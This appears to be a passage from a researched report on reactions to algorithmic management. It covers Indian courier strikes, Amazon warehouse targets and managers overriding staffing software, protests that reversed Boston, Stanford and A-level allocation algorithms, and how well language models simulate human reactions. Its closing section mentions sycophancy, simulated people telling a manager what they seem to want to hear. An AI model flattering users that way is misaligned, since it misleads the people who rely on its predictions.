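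Inc42 reported that more than 200,000 workers logged off. Zomato and Blinkit, both owned by Eternal, still delivered a record 7.5 million orders that day. Eternal's founder, Deepinder Goyal, said in a post quoted by Free Press Journal's *Swiggy, Zomato, Magicpin Report Record New Year's Eve Orders* that more than 450,000 couriers had worked and that the strike calls had not affected deliveries.

The strike could have been large even though the apps had a record night, because demand was unusually high and nobody knows how many orders they would have delivered without the strike. It is also unclear whether the strike raised couriers' pay. It didn't if the incentives were the same as in earlier years, but the companies did not compare them in their statements.

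Dynamic pay can also weaken a strike without anyone at the company intending it. When some couriers log off, a surge formula raises pay for those who keep working. In Granovetter's model, a growing strike draws more people in, but with surge pay, workers also give up more money by joining as the strike grows. A large pool of spare workers puts the strikers in a still weaker position. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes research in which workers had little or no leverage when there were too many of them for the available work. The paper suggests strategies such as taking shifts.

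The strikers had more success with the government. The News Minute's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim, other platforms to follow suit?* reports that India's labor minister met with the companies after the New Year's Eve strike, and they agreed to remove delivery-time promises from their advertising and social media. Blinkit was the first to change its slogan. According to Rediff (2026), Zepto replaced "delivered in 10 minutes" with "delivered in minutes," and Swiggy began calling Instamart a grocery delivery app.

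The strike was probably not the only reason. ThePrint notes that a member of parliament had already raised the issue and a union had sent the minister its demands on December 24. The union also complained to the National Human Rights Commission the day before Blinkit's change became public.

The new slogans did not necessarily change the work. In mid-January, *10-min tag goes, sprint remains* (Hussain and Khan, 2026) reported that incentives still depended on speed and that couriers still faced penalties for pausing or rejecting orders. A union told Rediff that Blinkit's app was still showing delivery times of under ten minutes. Couriers interviewed for Media India Group's *Blinkit, Zepto drop 10-minute delivery promise after worker protests* (2026) were glad the promise was gone but said their unstable earnings were still a problem.

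Goyal had argued before the change that the promise put no pressure on couriers. The Week (2026) quotes his figures for Blinkit in 2025, when the average order took a trip of 2.03 kilometers and about eight minutes of driving. That is roughly 15 kilometers an hour, which is not reckless, but an average doesn't show how fast couriers rode when an order was late.

Low pay can also make people hurry, even without a deadline. Suppose a courier earns 50 rupees an order and delivers three orders an hour. If the fee drops to 40 rupees, she has to deliver nearly four an hour to earn the same. A company could delete every mention of ten-minute delivery and still give her a reason to speed.

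The dispute was still going in August 2026, when two unions in the southern state of Telangana called an indefinite strike. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Government Holds Emergency Meet Ahead of Gig Workers' Strike* (2026) reported that one union's president had called for an end to the ten-minute option and a return to the old pay structure, so neither demand appears to have been settled. The unions also wanted fair minimum fares, according to *Telangana Gig Workers Postpone Strike for 10 Days After Govt Assurance* (2026). They postponed the strike after the state's labor minister promised to take their demands to the chief minister.

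## Warehouses: fieldwork, internal documents and strikes

Unlike couriers, warehouse workers usually can't turn down a task or switch to a competitor mid-shift, because they have fixed hours and a manager on the floor. But that manager can cancel an unfair warning or ignore what the software recommends, so an employer has to consider how both workers and managers will react. The best evidence on both comes from Amazon. Researchers have studied its workers, and internal documents reported in 2026 describe its managers.

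### Rates, idle time and warnings

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes two years of research on Amazon's American warehouses. Cheon read three of the workers' online communities, at times for 20 hours a week, and interviewed 16 members from 16 warehouses in 12 states. *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024* (Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues, 2024) presents UK research done for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The researchers interviewed 22 workers, toured two sites in Manchester, visited picket lines and got written answers from Amazon. Online forums and picket lines attract people with complaints, so neither study can show how many workers resent the system.

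Stowers shelve items, pickers collect them, and packers box them, and all of them scan barcodes as they go. The software uses the time between scans to calculate each worker's rate, which is the number of items they handle per hour. In the American forums, workers reported a standard of over 200 items an hour for new pickers and 420 in the busiest season.

The same scans reveal idle time, which Amazon calls "time off task." If a worker scans nothing for roughly two to five minutes (workers gave different figures), they may have to explain the gap to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of idle time would mean instant dismissal. Some gaps occur because a scanner has logged someone out, a conveyor belt has stopped, or the job involves little scanning. One worker who trained new staff, for example, had to enter a code by hand to avoid looking idle.

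Managers decide whether to accept a worker's explanation, and two workers said being on good terms with the manager helped. Alibaba's pickers thought an algorithm would treat them more fairly than a person would, but at Amazon favoritism can return whenever a person has to correct the software's mistakes.

Low rates can lead to warnings. The Verge, a technology site, obtained documents about a system that automatically issued warnings and dismissals, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*. Amazon said supervisors could override it. In the UK, managers use a program called ADAPT to give workers positive and negative marks. One worker said that anyone with three negative marks gets a meeting and a warning, and then can't change department or warehouse for six months. A worker warned for picking too slowly may therefore have to stay in that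 job for those six months.

### A target that follows the workers

Amazon told a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that its targets combine a worker's own natural rate with a site rate, which depends on the average speed there over the previous four weeks. Amazon also told Ustek Spilda and colleagues that it does not use "some faceless algorithms" to set rates, and that rates rise when a site finds a better way of working. The workers in their study had never had a clear explanation of the rates, and one said, "All we know is you have to work like hell."

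A target that follows the average can rise because of how workers react to it. Suppose 100 pickers each handle 300 items an hour, and 20 of them find a trick that raises their recorded rate to 375. The site average is now 315, and the other 80 are about 5% below it even though they haven't slowed down. The utility company that Homans studied left its standard alone when its clerks beat it. With a moving average, the extra work they gave would have raised the standard. Amazon's allowance for each person's natural rate may reduce this effect.

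Comparing workers with each other adds to the pressure. Workers told Ustek Spilda and colleagues that people in the slowest 5% risk questioning, coaching or a negative mark. There is always a slowest 5%, however fast everyone works, so one person can leave that group only if someone else takes their place.

Robots have made the work better in some ways and worse in others. At sites where robots bring the shelves to the pickers, people no longer walk 15 kilometers or more a day. But someone who had moved from a manual site to a robotic one said the expected rate rose from about 70 items an hour to at least 180. Pickers at robotic sites also stand alone at fixed stations, which one worker described as "a kind of cage." Amazon says its robots reduce physical strain and that it has 50% fewer injuries than other retail and logistics businesses in the UK.

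Some workers get used to the pace. One packer never reached the target when he started, but after several years he hit it without trying and got bored if he slowed down. He didn't see this as a benefit and thought Amazon wanted to "programme" him to reach the target without noticing.

### Tricks for keeping the rate up

Workers told Cheon and Erickson about many ways to look faster or get a little more rest. The last column of the table is partly inference, because nobody measured the effects.

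| What the worker does | What the software records | Likely effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Scans one book and its shelf ten times, then puts away ten identical books together | Ten very fast stows | Less effort for the same result, if the worker counts correctly |
| Prints the barcodes for items and shelves and scans them in one place | Very fast picking | Fewer trips, but less accurate records of where people were |
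| Logs out for five minutes to get rid of a list with items far apart | A new list, probably a better one | Someone else gets the bad list |
| Handles many chocolate bars first and a popcorn machine later | A high rate with time to spare | The same items in a different order |
| Asks a friend to stow an item at their station | No idle time | A longer break, at the cost of a short walk for the friend |

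Cheon and Erickson think most of these tricks suit management, because workers use them to keep their rates high. They compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory, where workers enjoyed trying to beat their quotas and so produced more for the company. Cameron's ride-hailing drivers, who felt skilled when they manipulated the app, are a similar case.

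But workers can raise their recorded rates without getting more work done. A worker who logs out of a bad list passes it to a colleague. One worker said that Amazon's biggest problem was stock that did not match its records, and miscounting a pile of books makes this worse. Because of these tricks, a program that uses the same data to set staffing levels can get them wrong.

### Software that moves people every few minutes

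In June 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing a program called Full Facility Load Balancing. About every three minutes, it recalculates how many people each part of a warehouse needs, then recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's internal documents put the possible savings at nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

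The estimate is about $28 per hour saved, a plausible cost for an hour of warehouse labor including benefits. If the planners multiplied the hours saved by that cost, they counted every hour at full value and subtracted nothing for resignations, slower work or mistakes. Some of those hours may also be slack that workers use to recover, as in the slack-hours example.

A second Business Insider report, in July, described resistance from managers. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, explains that some managers ignored the recommendations and others asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. Amazon had also begun to test enforcement, which limited managers' ability to depart from the recommendations. Soon after the first test, a manager wrote that enforcement should be turned off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed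 to turn it off temporarily. According to internal documents, some warehouses also kept too many staff, edited time records to hide hours or used loopholes to get around the rules.

Amazon's planners took the overrides as a reason to give managers less freedom. They wrote that good recommendations were not enough if managers could ignore them, and that Amazon could not measure the program's accuracy without enforcing it. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026" from a planning document. One of Amazon's measures of success for the year was fewer interventions by managers, and blocking an intervention would count equally toward that goal whether the intervention was good or bad.

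Amazon said the July report's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the software at a small number of American sites, where the software gave managers better information and managers still made the final decisions. According to Amazon, the complaints came from a handful of managers in a channel meant for feedback, the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and the planning document came from an early stage. The company also said it would improve the system before any wider launch.

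Amazon's statement that managers make the final decisions is hard to reconcile with its written plan for "hard enforcement," unless it has since dropped the plan. However, a few leaked messages are not enough to establish how many managers objected, and a pilot is supposed to reveal problems.

### Why managers overrode it

Some of the managers' complaints were about faults that anyone could check. They said packages kept circulating through the building instead of being processed the first time, and that workers couldn't take on new tasks while different systems synchronized. If they were right, the program needed repair, whatever the managers' motives.

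Managers also complained that the program lacked soft information. They said it overreacted to brief dips in volume and took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it knew that a 250-pound man was "way better at chasing" than a 67-year-old woman who weighed less than 100 pounds. Amazon could not simply add this kind of knowledge to the data, because American law restricts age discrimination and software that assigned tasks by age might be illegal. A manager who does the same informally might also be breaking the law.

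An earlier Amazon program had similar problems. In the spring of 2019, executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on staffing software called AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if something went wrong but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. BloombergQuint reports that AutoFlow at first overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. "My team would operate better than the software," said the man who ran the shipping department. But AutoFlow improved over time, so both the managers' early distrust and Amazon's decision to keep using it may have been justified. The new program updates five times as often, which gives it more chances to react to a dip that will soon pass.

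There is also evidence that managers were protecting their own staffing. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that they distrusted the recommendations particularly when following them could leave their own area short-staffed. Before these documents came out, a worker had also told Cheon and Erickson that managers "hide hours in the system" because Amazon judges them on the volume they process per labor hour.

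Suppose an area processes 20,000 packages with 100 hours of labor, or 200 an hour. If the manager records ten of those hours under another activity, the recorded rate rises to 222. Spare staff would normally lower a manager's score, but hiding their hours lets the manager keep them without that penalty. A program that learns from these records will then estimate that 90 hours are enough for 20,000 packages. The next day it recommends too few people, and the manager on duty, who may not be the one who hid the hours, has a legitimate reason to override it.

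Keeping spare workers can also be sensible. Suppose it costs $140 to keep five workers for an hour in case volume recovers. If volume recovers one time in ten and being short-staffed then costs $2,000 in late packages, the expected loss from letting them go is $200, so the manager should keep them. If a shortage costs only $1,000, the expected loss is $100, and the manager should let them go. A manager who is blamed for every shortage will probably keep them in both cases.

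If managers overrode the program mainly because they had better information, they would sometimes have released people it wanted to keep, and their overrides would have helped the whole building. If they were mainly protecting their own areas, they would nearly always have kept or added staff at other areas' expense. Most of the reported disputes were about keeping people, which favors the second explanation. But few managers would write to an engineer to complain that they had too many staff, so the messages may overrepresent these disputes.

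Amazon has a point about enforcement, because it can't tell whether a recommendation works if nobody follows it. But if it enforced the program everywhere, it couldn't learn what managers would have achieved without it. Enforcing the program only at some randomly chosen sites would let Amazon compare the two.

Enforcement could also give managers who can't override the system more reason to hide hours, which would make the data worse. Open overrides at least leave a record that engineers can study. Amazon seems committed to more automation in any case. Kamnani, in *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, describes a separate labor-planning platform that serves more than 100 sort centers and moves them toward "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

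### Did Amazon miss the costs or accept them?

There is some reason to think that Amazon knew the consequences of its workers' reactions and accepted them. Axios' *Amazon's relentless worker churn* (2021), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported turnover of about 150% a year. A company would almost certainly notice turnover at that rate, which replaces its entire hourly workforce every eight months. Vazquez, now an attorney for the Teamsters union, which organizes Amazon workers, summarized the investigation as showing that Amazon's business model relied on turnover by design.

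High turnover can be profitable. Suppose a demanding work rate gets an extra $3 of output per hour from each worker but makes people leave after eight months. Over those eight months, or about 1,300 hours, each worker produces an extra $3,900. If replacing someone costs $3,000, the employer still gains $900 per worker.

But this calculation holds only if there is always another applicant. According to internal Amazon research that the news site Recode reported in 2022, the company could run out of people to hire. Suppose a warehouse has 2,000 jobs and 30,000 potential recruits within commuting distance. At 150% turnover it hires 3,000 people a year, so if nobody is rehired, the supply lasts ten years. If five such warehouses share the same recruits, it lasts two years. Each warehouse's own accounts would show a steady cost per hire until applicants became scarce.

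The internal research covered lower turnover and higher pay as ways to extend the supply of workers. According to Fortune (2022), it also included automation, but even a 25% gain in productivity by 2024 would have delayed the shortage only slightly. Amazon told Recode that the document was one of many drafts staff write to test assumptions, and that it did not reflect the actual situation.

Even so, Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager in Phoenix until early 2022, said Amazon was so worried about losing people that it rolled back the policies he was supposed to enforce. "It was almost impossible to get fired as a worker," he said. This is only one former manager's account, and it fits both views. Amazon may have relaxed its rules because it discovered a loss of workers it had overlooked, or because a loss it had knowingly accepted became too high.

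The two views may also be true of different parts of the same company. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) reports that Amazon has recorded workers' complaints site by site and scored each warehouse's risk of labor trouble. But its productivity software did not necessarily use information held by other departments. According to a New York Times investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Amazon's computers treated a drop in output as the worker's fault.

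According to the investigation, Amazon stopped firing people for low output early in the pandemic but didn't announce this clearly at its warehouse on Staten Island in New York. Some workers there still feared losing their jobs if they slowed down. This mistake is hard to explain as a deliberate choice, because Amazon gave up the threat of dismissal and got little of the goodwill it could have expected in return.

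Amazon probably knew what individual resignations cost and accepted it, at least while applicants were plentiful. There is stronger evidence that it overlooked their combined effect on the supply of workers. Its researchers eventually noticed the problem, but the people who set the rates may not have taken it into account. If the researchers' warning led Amazon to relax its rules, it may also have helped prevent the shortage they predicted.

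Automation could make turnover less expensive for Amazon. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's warehouses employ fewer people on average than at any time in the past 16 years. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Mulls Plan to Automate 600K Warehouse Jobs*, which draws on documents seen by the New York Times, reports that Amazon is considering replacing as many as 600,000 jobs with robots. The planners had considered how communities would react, but instead of changing the decision, they proposed managing the reaction with parades and toy drives to make Amazon look like a "good corporate citizen." Amazon said the plans reflected the view of one team.

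### What workers strike over

Pay and union recognition have been more prominent in warehouse disputes than work rates or monitoring. In August 2022, when inflation was high, Amazon raised starting pay in the UK to between £10.50 and £11.45 an hour. One worker remembered managers offering an extra 50p and the whole warehouse walking out. Workers at other sites slowed down or staged sit-ins. The GMB union then campaigned for £15 an hour and recognition from Amazon. By April 2024, Amazon's lowest starting pay had risen to £12.30, but workers still told Ustek Spilda and colleagues that it was too little for the effort.

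That complaint is about the rate as well as the wage. A picker paid £11 an hour earns about 16p per item at 70 items an hour, and about 6p at 180. Robots do much of the extra work, so the faster picker isn't necessarily working two and a half times as hard. But a worker who feels exhausted at the new pace may ask for higher pay because that is easier to negotiate than a target nobody has explained. An employer that classified the dispute as purely about pay could miss the problem with the pace.

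Press describes Amazon records from American warehouses that also contain a mixture of complaints. At a site in New York State, the company listed complaints about pay, time off in bad weather and a shortage of scanners and batteries. At one in Pontiac, Michigan, where workers had gone on strike, it listed problems with safety and leadership. Equipment shortages can also affect the rate, since a picker whose scanner has a flat battery may look idle.

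In November 2026 Amazon had to accept a union contract in Canada, its first in North America (Henry-Fellows, 2026, *Amazon forced to accept Canadian union contract, its first in North America*). Workers who organize over pay or recognition can later use a contract to challenge rates and warnings, if they negotiate terms that cover both.

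## Public allocation plans withdrawn after protest

Parents and students can embarrass the people who run a school district or an exam system, even if they can't easily leave it. In 2017 and 2020, protesters forced two public bodies and a university hospital to withdraw algorithms' plans for allocating convenient school hours, vaccine doses and exam grades, each within about two weeks of its release. Because the protests were quick and public, it is easier to work out what the designers could have known beforehand than it is in a warehouse.

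### School start times in Boston

Boston's 125 public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three of them each morning. The hours had barely changed since 1990. About 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., which pediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary students finished after 4 p.m. Scharfenberg reports in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* that schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to start between 8 and 9, the times parents like best.

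The district asked researchers at MIT to find better times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes their program. It gave each possible start time at each school a penalty for every objective, such as later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, good hours for schools with many special-education students, and fewer buses. It then minimized the weighted total, using weights the district chose. Starting from one set of times, it picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this until the total stopped improving. It also had to meet constraints. For example, large neighboring high schools could not finish at the same time, because their students would crowd the same transit stops.

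The resulting plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. to 6% and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. to 15%. It would also have freed up to $18 million for classrooms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., compared with 39% of white students, the best-served group, under the old hours.

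Boston's plan would have changed the hours of 84% of schools. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 17 elementary schools faced a shift of two hours or more. Some would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents who worked until five would have needed hours of extra child care, and one parent found that after-school care for two children already cost over $700 a month.

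The School Committee unanimously approved the plan's priorities on December 6, 2017, and the district released the new hours at about the same time. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against them. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that parents booed the superintendent, Tommy Chang, as he explained the plan at a meeting the following week. On December 15, Chang paused the plan and invited families to ten public meetings. A week later, on the day of a planned demonstration at City Hall, he dropped the new hours. In his letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted to "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended."

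The old hours stayed in place for the next school year, but Boston kept the bus routes that the same researchers had designed. Those routes used 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year, while the average student's ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The routes drew no similar protest, which suggests that parents minded the new hours more than the software, although some had carried signs reading "Families over algorithms."

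The protesters did not represent everyone the plan affected. Ito (2018), in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, recalls a photo in which nearly all of them were white, though white families made up about 15% of the district. Ito, who had supported the protest, later decided that the plan was better than the old hours for most people, and thought the families who gained had probably followed the issue less closely. However, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, also opposed the plan, because parents in low-wage jobs would find it hardest to rearrange their work. In its equity analysis, the district had compared which groups got good hours, but groups with equal shares of good hours could still differ in how hard it was for them to adjust.

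### What Boston knew beforehand

The district had asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7, and 6,365 parents answered. The researchers turned the ratings into a satisfaction score that the program could maximize. But each extra point could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Also, every start time had supporters and critics at every school, so the district stopped optimizing the score and focused on its broader aims.

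That reasoning did not account for how strongly people objected. A school where a few parents mildly dislike the new time and a school where half of them would have to change their working hours both have critics, but only the second is likely to face a large protest. The survey also measured how much people liked each time, not how hard it would be to switch. Boston's parents may have judged the new hours against their existing schedules, much as New Jersey's police officers judged their raises against what they had demanded.

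Officials had some hints of the protest beforehand. Three weeks before the vote, slides in Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) quoted a teacher at a school that started at 9:30, who wrote "please don't change us!" Officials expected some pushback, but Scharfenberg reports that nobody anticipated its size. Asking for people's views and then setting them aside may have made it worse. In *BPS Parent*, an opinion piece in the Dorchester Reporter, a parent at one meeting complains, "you can’t ask us what we want, then do what you want."

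The program could have limited the largest shifts by penalizing long changes more heavily per minute than short ones. Bertsimas and colleagues had explored a penalty for moving a school away from its current time, though this was not one of the plan's main objectives. Suppose one plan moves ten schools by 15 minutes each and another moves a single school by 150 minutes. With a fixed penalty per minute, the total is the same for both plans. If the penalty is the square of each change, the total is 2,250 for the first plan and 22,500 for the second, so the program will avoid a large shift unless it brings a very large benefit.

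Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed a simpler rule, that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. Either limit would probably have given up some of the savings and gains in equity. The program was built to compare such trade-offs, so the district could have seen how much it would lose before releasing the plan.

### The first vaccine doses at Stanford

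In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, had 5,000 doses for its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. It ranked its staff with a formula intended to be fair, but the formula selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training), according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 91*. Many residents were treating COVID patients at the time. In a letter quoted by KQED (2020), their representatives complained that the list included some senior faculty who had worked from home since March.

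The formula used rules written by hand, not machine learning, according to PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s vaccine distribution algorithm*. According to an email quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Only seven of Stanford’s first 5,000 vaccines were designated for medical residents* (2020), residents ranked low because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation.

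In a made-up version of the formula, staff get up to 10 points for age and up to 10 for the risk of infection where they work. A 65-year-old professor gets 7 points for age and 2 for a quiet office, or 9 in total. A 29-year-old resident on a COVID ward should get 2 for age and 9 for the ward, or 11. If the location field is blank, the resident gets only 2. Changing the weight on location would not help, because the resident's location score would still be zero.

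Stanford told staff on Tuesday, December 15, who would get the first doses. The residents' representatives sent their letter on Thursday, and on Friday residents and nurses demonstrated at the hospital. Stanford then apologized and dropped the formula. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reports that residents and fellows got more of the doses. Stanford also set up a committee to consider the interests of everyone involved.

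A resident told the paper that the hospital had left residents, program directors and department chairs out of the decision. Any of them could probably have predicted the reaction to a list with seven residents on it, as could anyone who had counted the names by job title, even without knowing about the missing locations. According to SorryWatch's blog post *Why would we second guess the algorithm*, the administration had realized its mistake by Tuesday. The post is a weak source, but if it is right, the residents were partly protesting how Stanford handled an error it already knew about.

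### A-level grades in England

In March 2020, the government canceled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the national exam regulator Ofqual, explains that students were instead to get the grade they would most likely have achieved. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Because some teachers grade more generously than others, Ofqual used a statistical model to keep grades comparable across schools and national results close to those of earlier years.

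For most classes, the model estimated how many students should get each grade, mainly from the school's past results in the subject and the students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades in the order the teacher had ranked the students. Ofqual (2020) decided to give a school's history more weight than its teachers' grades, and to ignore any trend of improvement.

Such a model can predict national results accurately and still give individual students the wrong grade. In a simplified case, 5% of a school's history students have failed in the past, and this year's class has 20 students. The model predicts one failure, so the lowest-ranked student fails. But if each student has an independent 5% chance of failing a real exam, nobody would fail in about 36% of such classes, and two or more would fail in about 26%. Across many such classes, the model gets the total number of failures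 about right, but in more than a third of them it fails a student who would have passed.

A strong student at a school with weak past results could likewise be denied a top grade. Students in very small classes did better because the model relied on their teachers' grades. Such classes are more common at private schools.

Results came out on August 13. The model had lowered about 39% of teachers' grades, and some students lost their university places. Students protested in the streets, and on August 17 the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students instead received their teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. No student was left with a grade below their teacher's, but grades rose well above those of earlier years, which the model had been meant to prevent.

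People had warned about the unfairness before the results came out. One person wrote in an email, released after a freedom-of-information request and reported in Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021), that there was "a significant danger that inequality will be baked into the system" and that the model would hurt improving schools. The writer did not predict street protests, but Scotland had already tried nearly the same approach and withdrew its lowered grades on August 11 after a week of protest, two days before England published its results.

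### Agreeing with the aims

Boston and England had both consulted the public, mostly about principles. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the model's aims. Boston's families supported later high school starts and putting the savings into classrooms, but The Regulatory Review found that the meetings had not effectively explained how each student's hours would change. People can sincerely support an aim and still protest when they learn what they will lose.

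Ofqual also told schools, in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), that it would not publish the precise workings of the model until results days. Schools therefore had no chance to test the final version on their own students and report the strangest results.

All three organizations could have sorted the output by how much each person or group stood to lose and checked the top of the list. This would have revealed the elementary schools whose schedules moved by two hours, the missing residents and the students whose grades had dropped furthest. It would not have predicted how many people would protest, because almost any allocation of something scarce leaves somebody worse off.

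The size of a protest also depends on how easily people can find each other. In each case, many people learned of their loss at about the same time, and most already belonged to a school or hospital with its own ways of spreading news. Some people will protest only after many others have, and these conditions probably made it easier for them to see others joining.

### Plans that nobody protests about

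These three plans are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often such plans fail. Three withdrawals would be far less alarming if public bodies had released 3,000 similar plans than if they had released ten. The cases are also weak evidence of why plans fail. All three organizations explained their methods poorly, for example, but many others may have done the same without provoking a protest.

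Two of Boston's designers later worked on a plan that San Francisco carried out. In 2021 the city changed the start times at all 133 of its schools, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Darden School of Business' *Optimization for school schedules* puts the saving in bus costs at more than $5 million. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) describe an interactive system for exploring the options, which they built because earlier projects had failed over policy issues despite good optimization. The system may have helped San Francisco avoid Boston's mistakes, but a state law also called for later high school starts, which gave opponents less hope of keeping the old hours. One success is also too little evidence to estimate how often such plans succeed.

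More recent software is meant to involve the public earlier. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) presents an open-source tool for deciding which children go to which school and discusses how hard it is for officials to build political support for any change.

Officials drop some plans before anyone outside sees them, so those plans leave no record of protest. Others survive because the people they hurt are too few or too scattered to force a reversal. To estimate how often allocation plans fail, researchers would have to list them when public bodies commission them and then follow every one.

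## How well language models predict human reactions and manage people

Boston could have used a language model to simulate parents' reactions to its new school hours before announcing them. A model can answer a question as if it were each of thousands of described people, such as a mother of two who works until five or a retired grandfather. Researchers have compared such answers with those of real people, mostly in surveys and laboratory experiments. Andon Labs has also put language models in charge of small businesses, where their decisions affect real customers and staff.

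### How a simulated survey works

The researcher first describes a person and a situation to the model. For the hypothetical supermarket, this might be a 34-year-old cashier with a young child, whose new rota has moved her from Tuesday afternoon to Saturday evening. The model then answers a question as that cashier, such as how likely she is, on a scale from 1 to 7, to look for another job. The researcher repeats this with several hundred descriptions and compares the answers with those of real staff.

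A model can do well on one comparison with human reactions and badly on another. For example, it might predict the average reaction correctly but not how much reactions vary, or correctly predict that an explanation makes a rota more acceptable but misjudge which people will still be angry.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt and his co-authors tested whether GPT-4, then one of the best models, could predict how different messages and scenarios affect people. They had it simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had involved about 105,000 people. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones (the maximum is 1), and human forecasters did no better. But correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right, since a model whose predictions were all twice the real effects would still have a correlation of 1. An employer could use such a model to choose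 between two announcements, but not to find out whether the reaction would cost $4,000 or $16,000.

Joon Sung Park and his co-authors tried to predict individuals' answers by interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each and giving the model each transcript before it answered as that person. Because people's own answers can change, each participant answered the questions twice, two weeks apart. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) explains that the researchers used this consistency as the ceiling for accuracy. On a standard social survey, the model matched about 69% of a person's answers, while people matched 81% of their own. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives the study's headline figure of 85%. When the model had only a few demographic facts instead of the interview, that adjusted figure was 71%. Few employers have a two-hour interview with every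 worker, and staff might not speak freely in one their employer had arranged.

### Models trained on human answers

Hewitt and Park used general-purpose models as they were. For *Centaur* (2024, published in Nature in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned one, training it further on data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts what a participant will choose next, such as which of two gambles.

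Fine-tuning consistently made the predictions more accurate on held-out data. But according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Centaur accounted for anywhere from just under 10% to over 90% of the variation in people's behavior, depending on the task. An employer facing a new kind of decision wouldn't know which of those tasks it most resembled.

Researchers also disagree about what a good fit means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur does remarkably well on its benchmark, but raises concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of the human mind. This could matter to an employer because a model that matches people's choices without reproducing the reasoning behind them may stop matching them in an unfamiliar situation, such as the first quarter in which a program cuts everyone's hours.

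*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used data closer to what an employer would want to know. Its dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, fine-tuning brought the best model's predicted distribution of answers 26% closer to the real one. The fine-tuned model also beat GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by 13%. These are relative gains, so a 26% improvement would reduce an error of 20 points only to about 15.

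*SimBench* (2025) gives a better idea of absolute accuracy. It tested 45 models on 20 datasets of how groups of people had answered questions. A score of 100 means the model reproduced the group's answers exactly, and 0 means it did no better than assuming every answer was equally popular. The best model scored about 41. Each tenfold increase in model size added roughly the same number of points. Models that were good at reasoning with a lot of knowledge also scored higher. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the test and would probably score higher.

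### Errors that an average hides

The people that language models simulate tend to be too alike. *SimBench* found a tradeoff between a model's ability to simulate diverse opinions and standard alignment, the training that makes it helpful and inoffensive. This is a serious problem for predicting resignations, because people who quit usually differ from the average employee.

Suppose 1,000 staff rate a new rota from 0 to 10, and everyone who rates it below 2 quits. If the ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, about 23 people quit. A language model that simulates these staff with the same average but half the standard deviation would predict that nobody quits.

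Strikes are even more sensitive to the spread of people's thresholds. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, where the average threshold is 25, nearly everyone ends up joining if the standard deviation is 13. Simulated workers with the same average but a standard deviation of 10 would produce a forecast of about one striker.

Simulated people can also be too agreeable. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, among the main obstacles to using such simulations. If a manager describes a new rota in the company's own words and asks whether staff will accept it, the simulated staff may accept it more readily than the real staff would.

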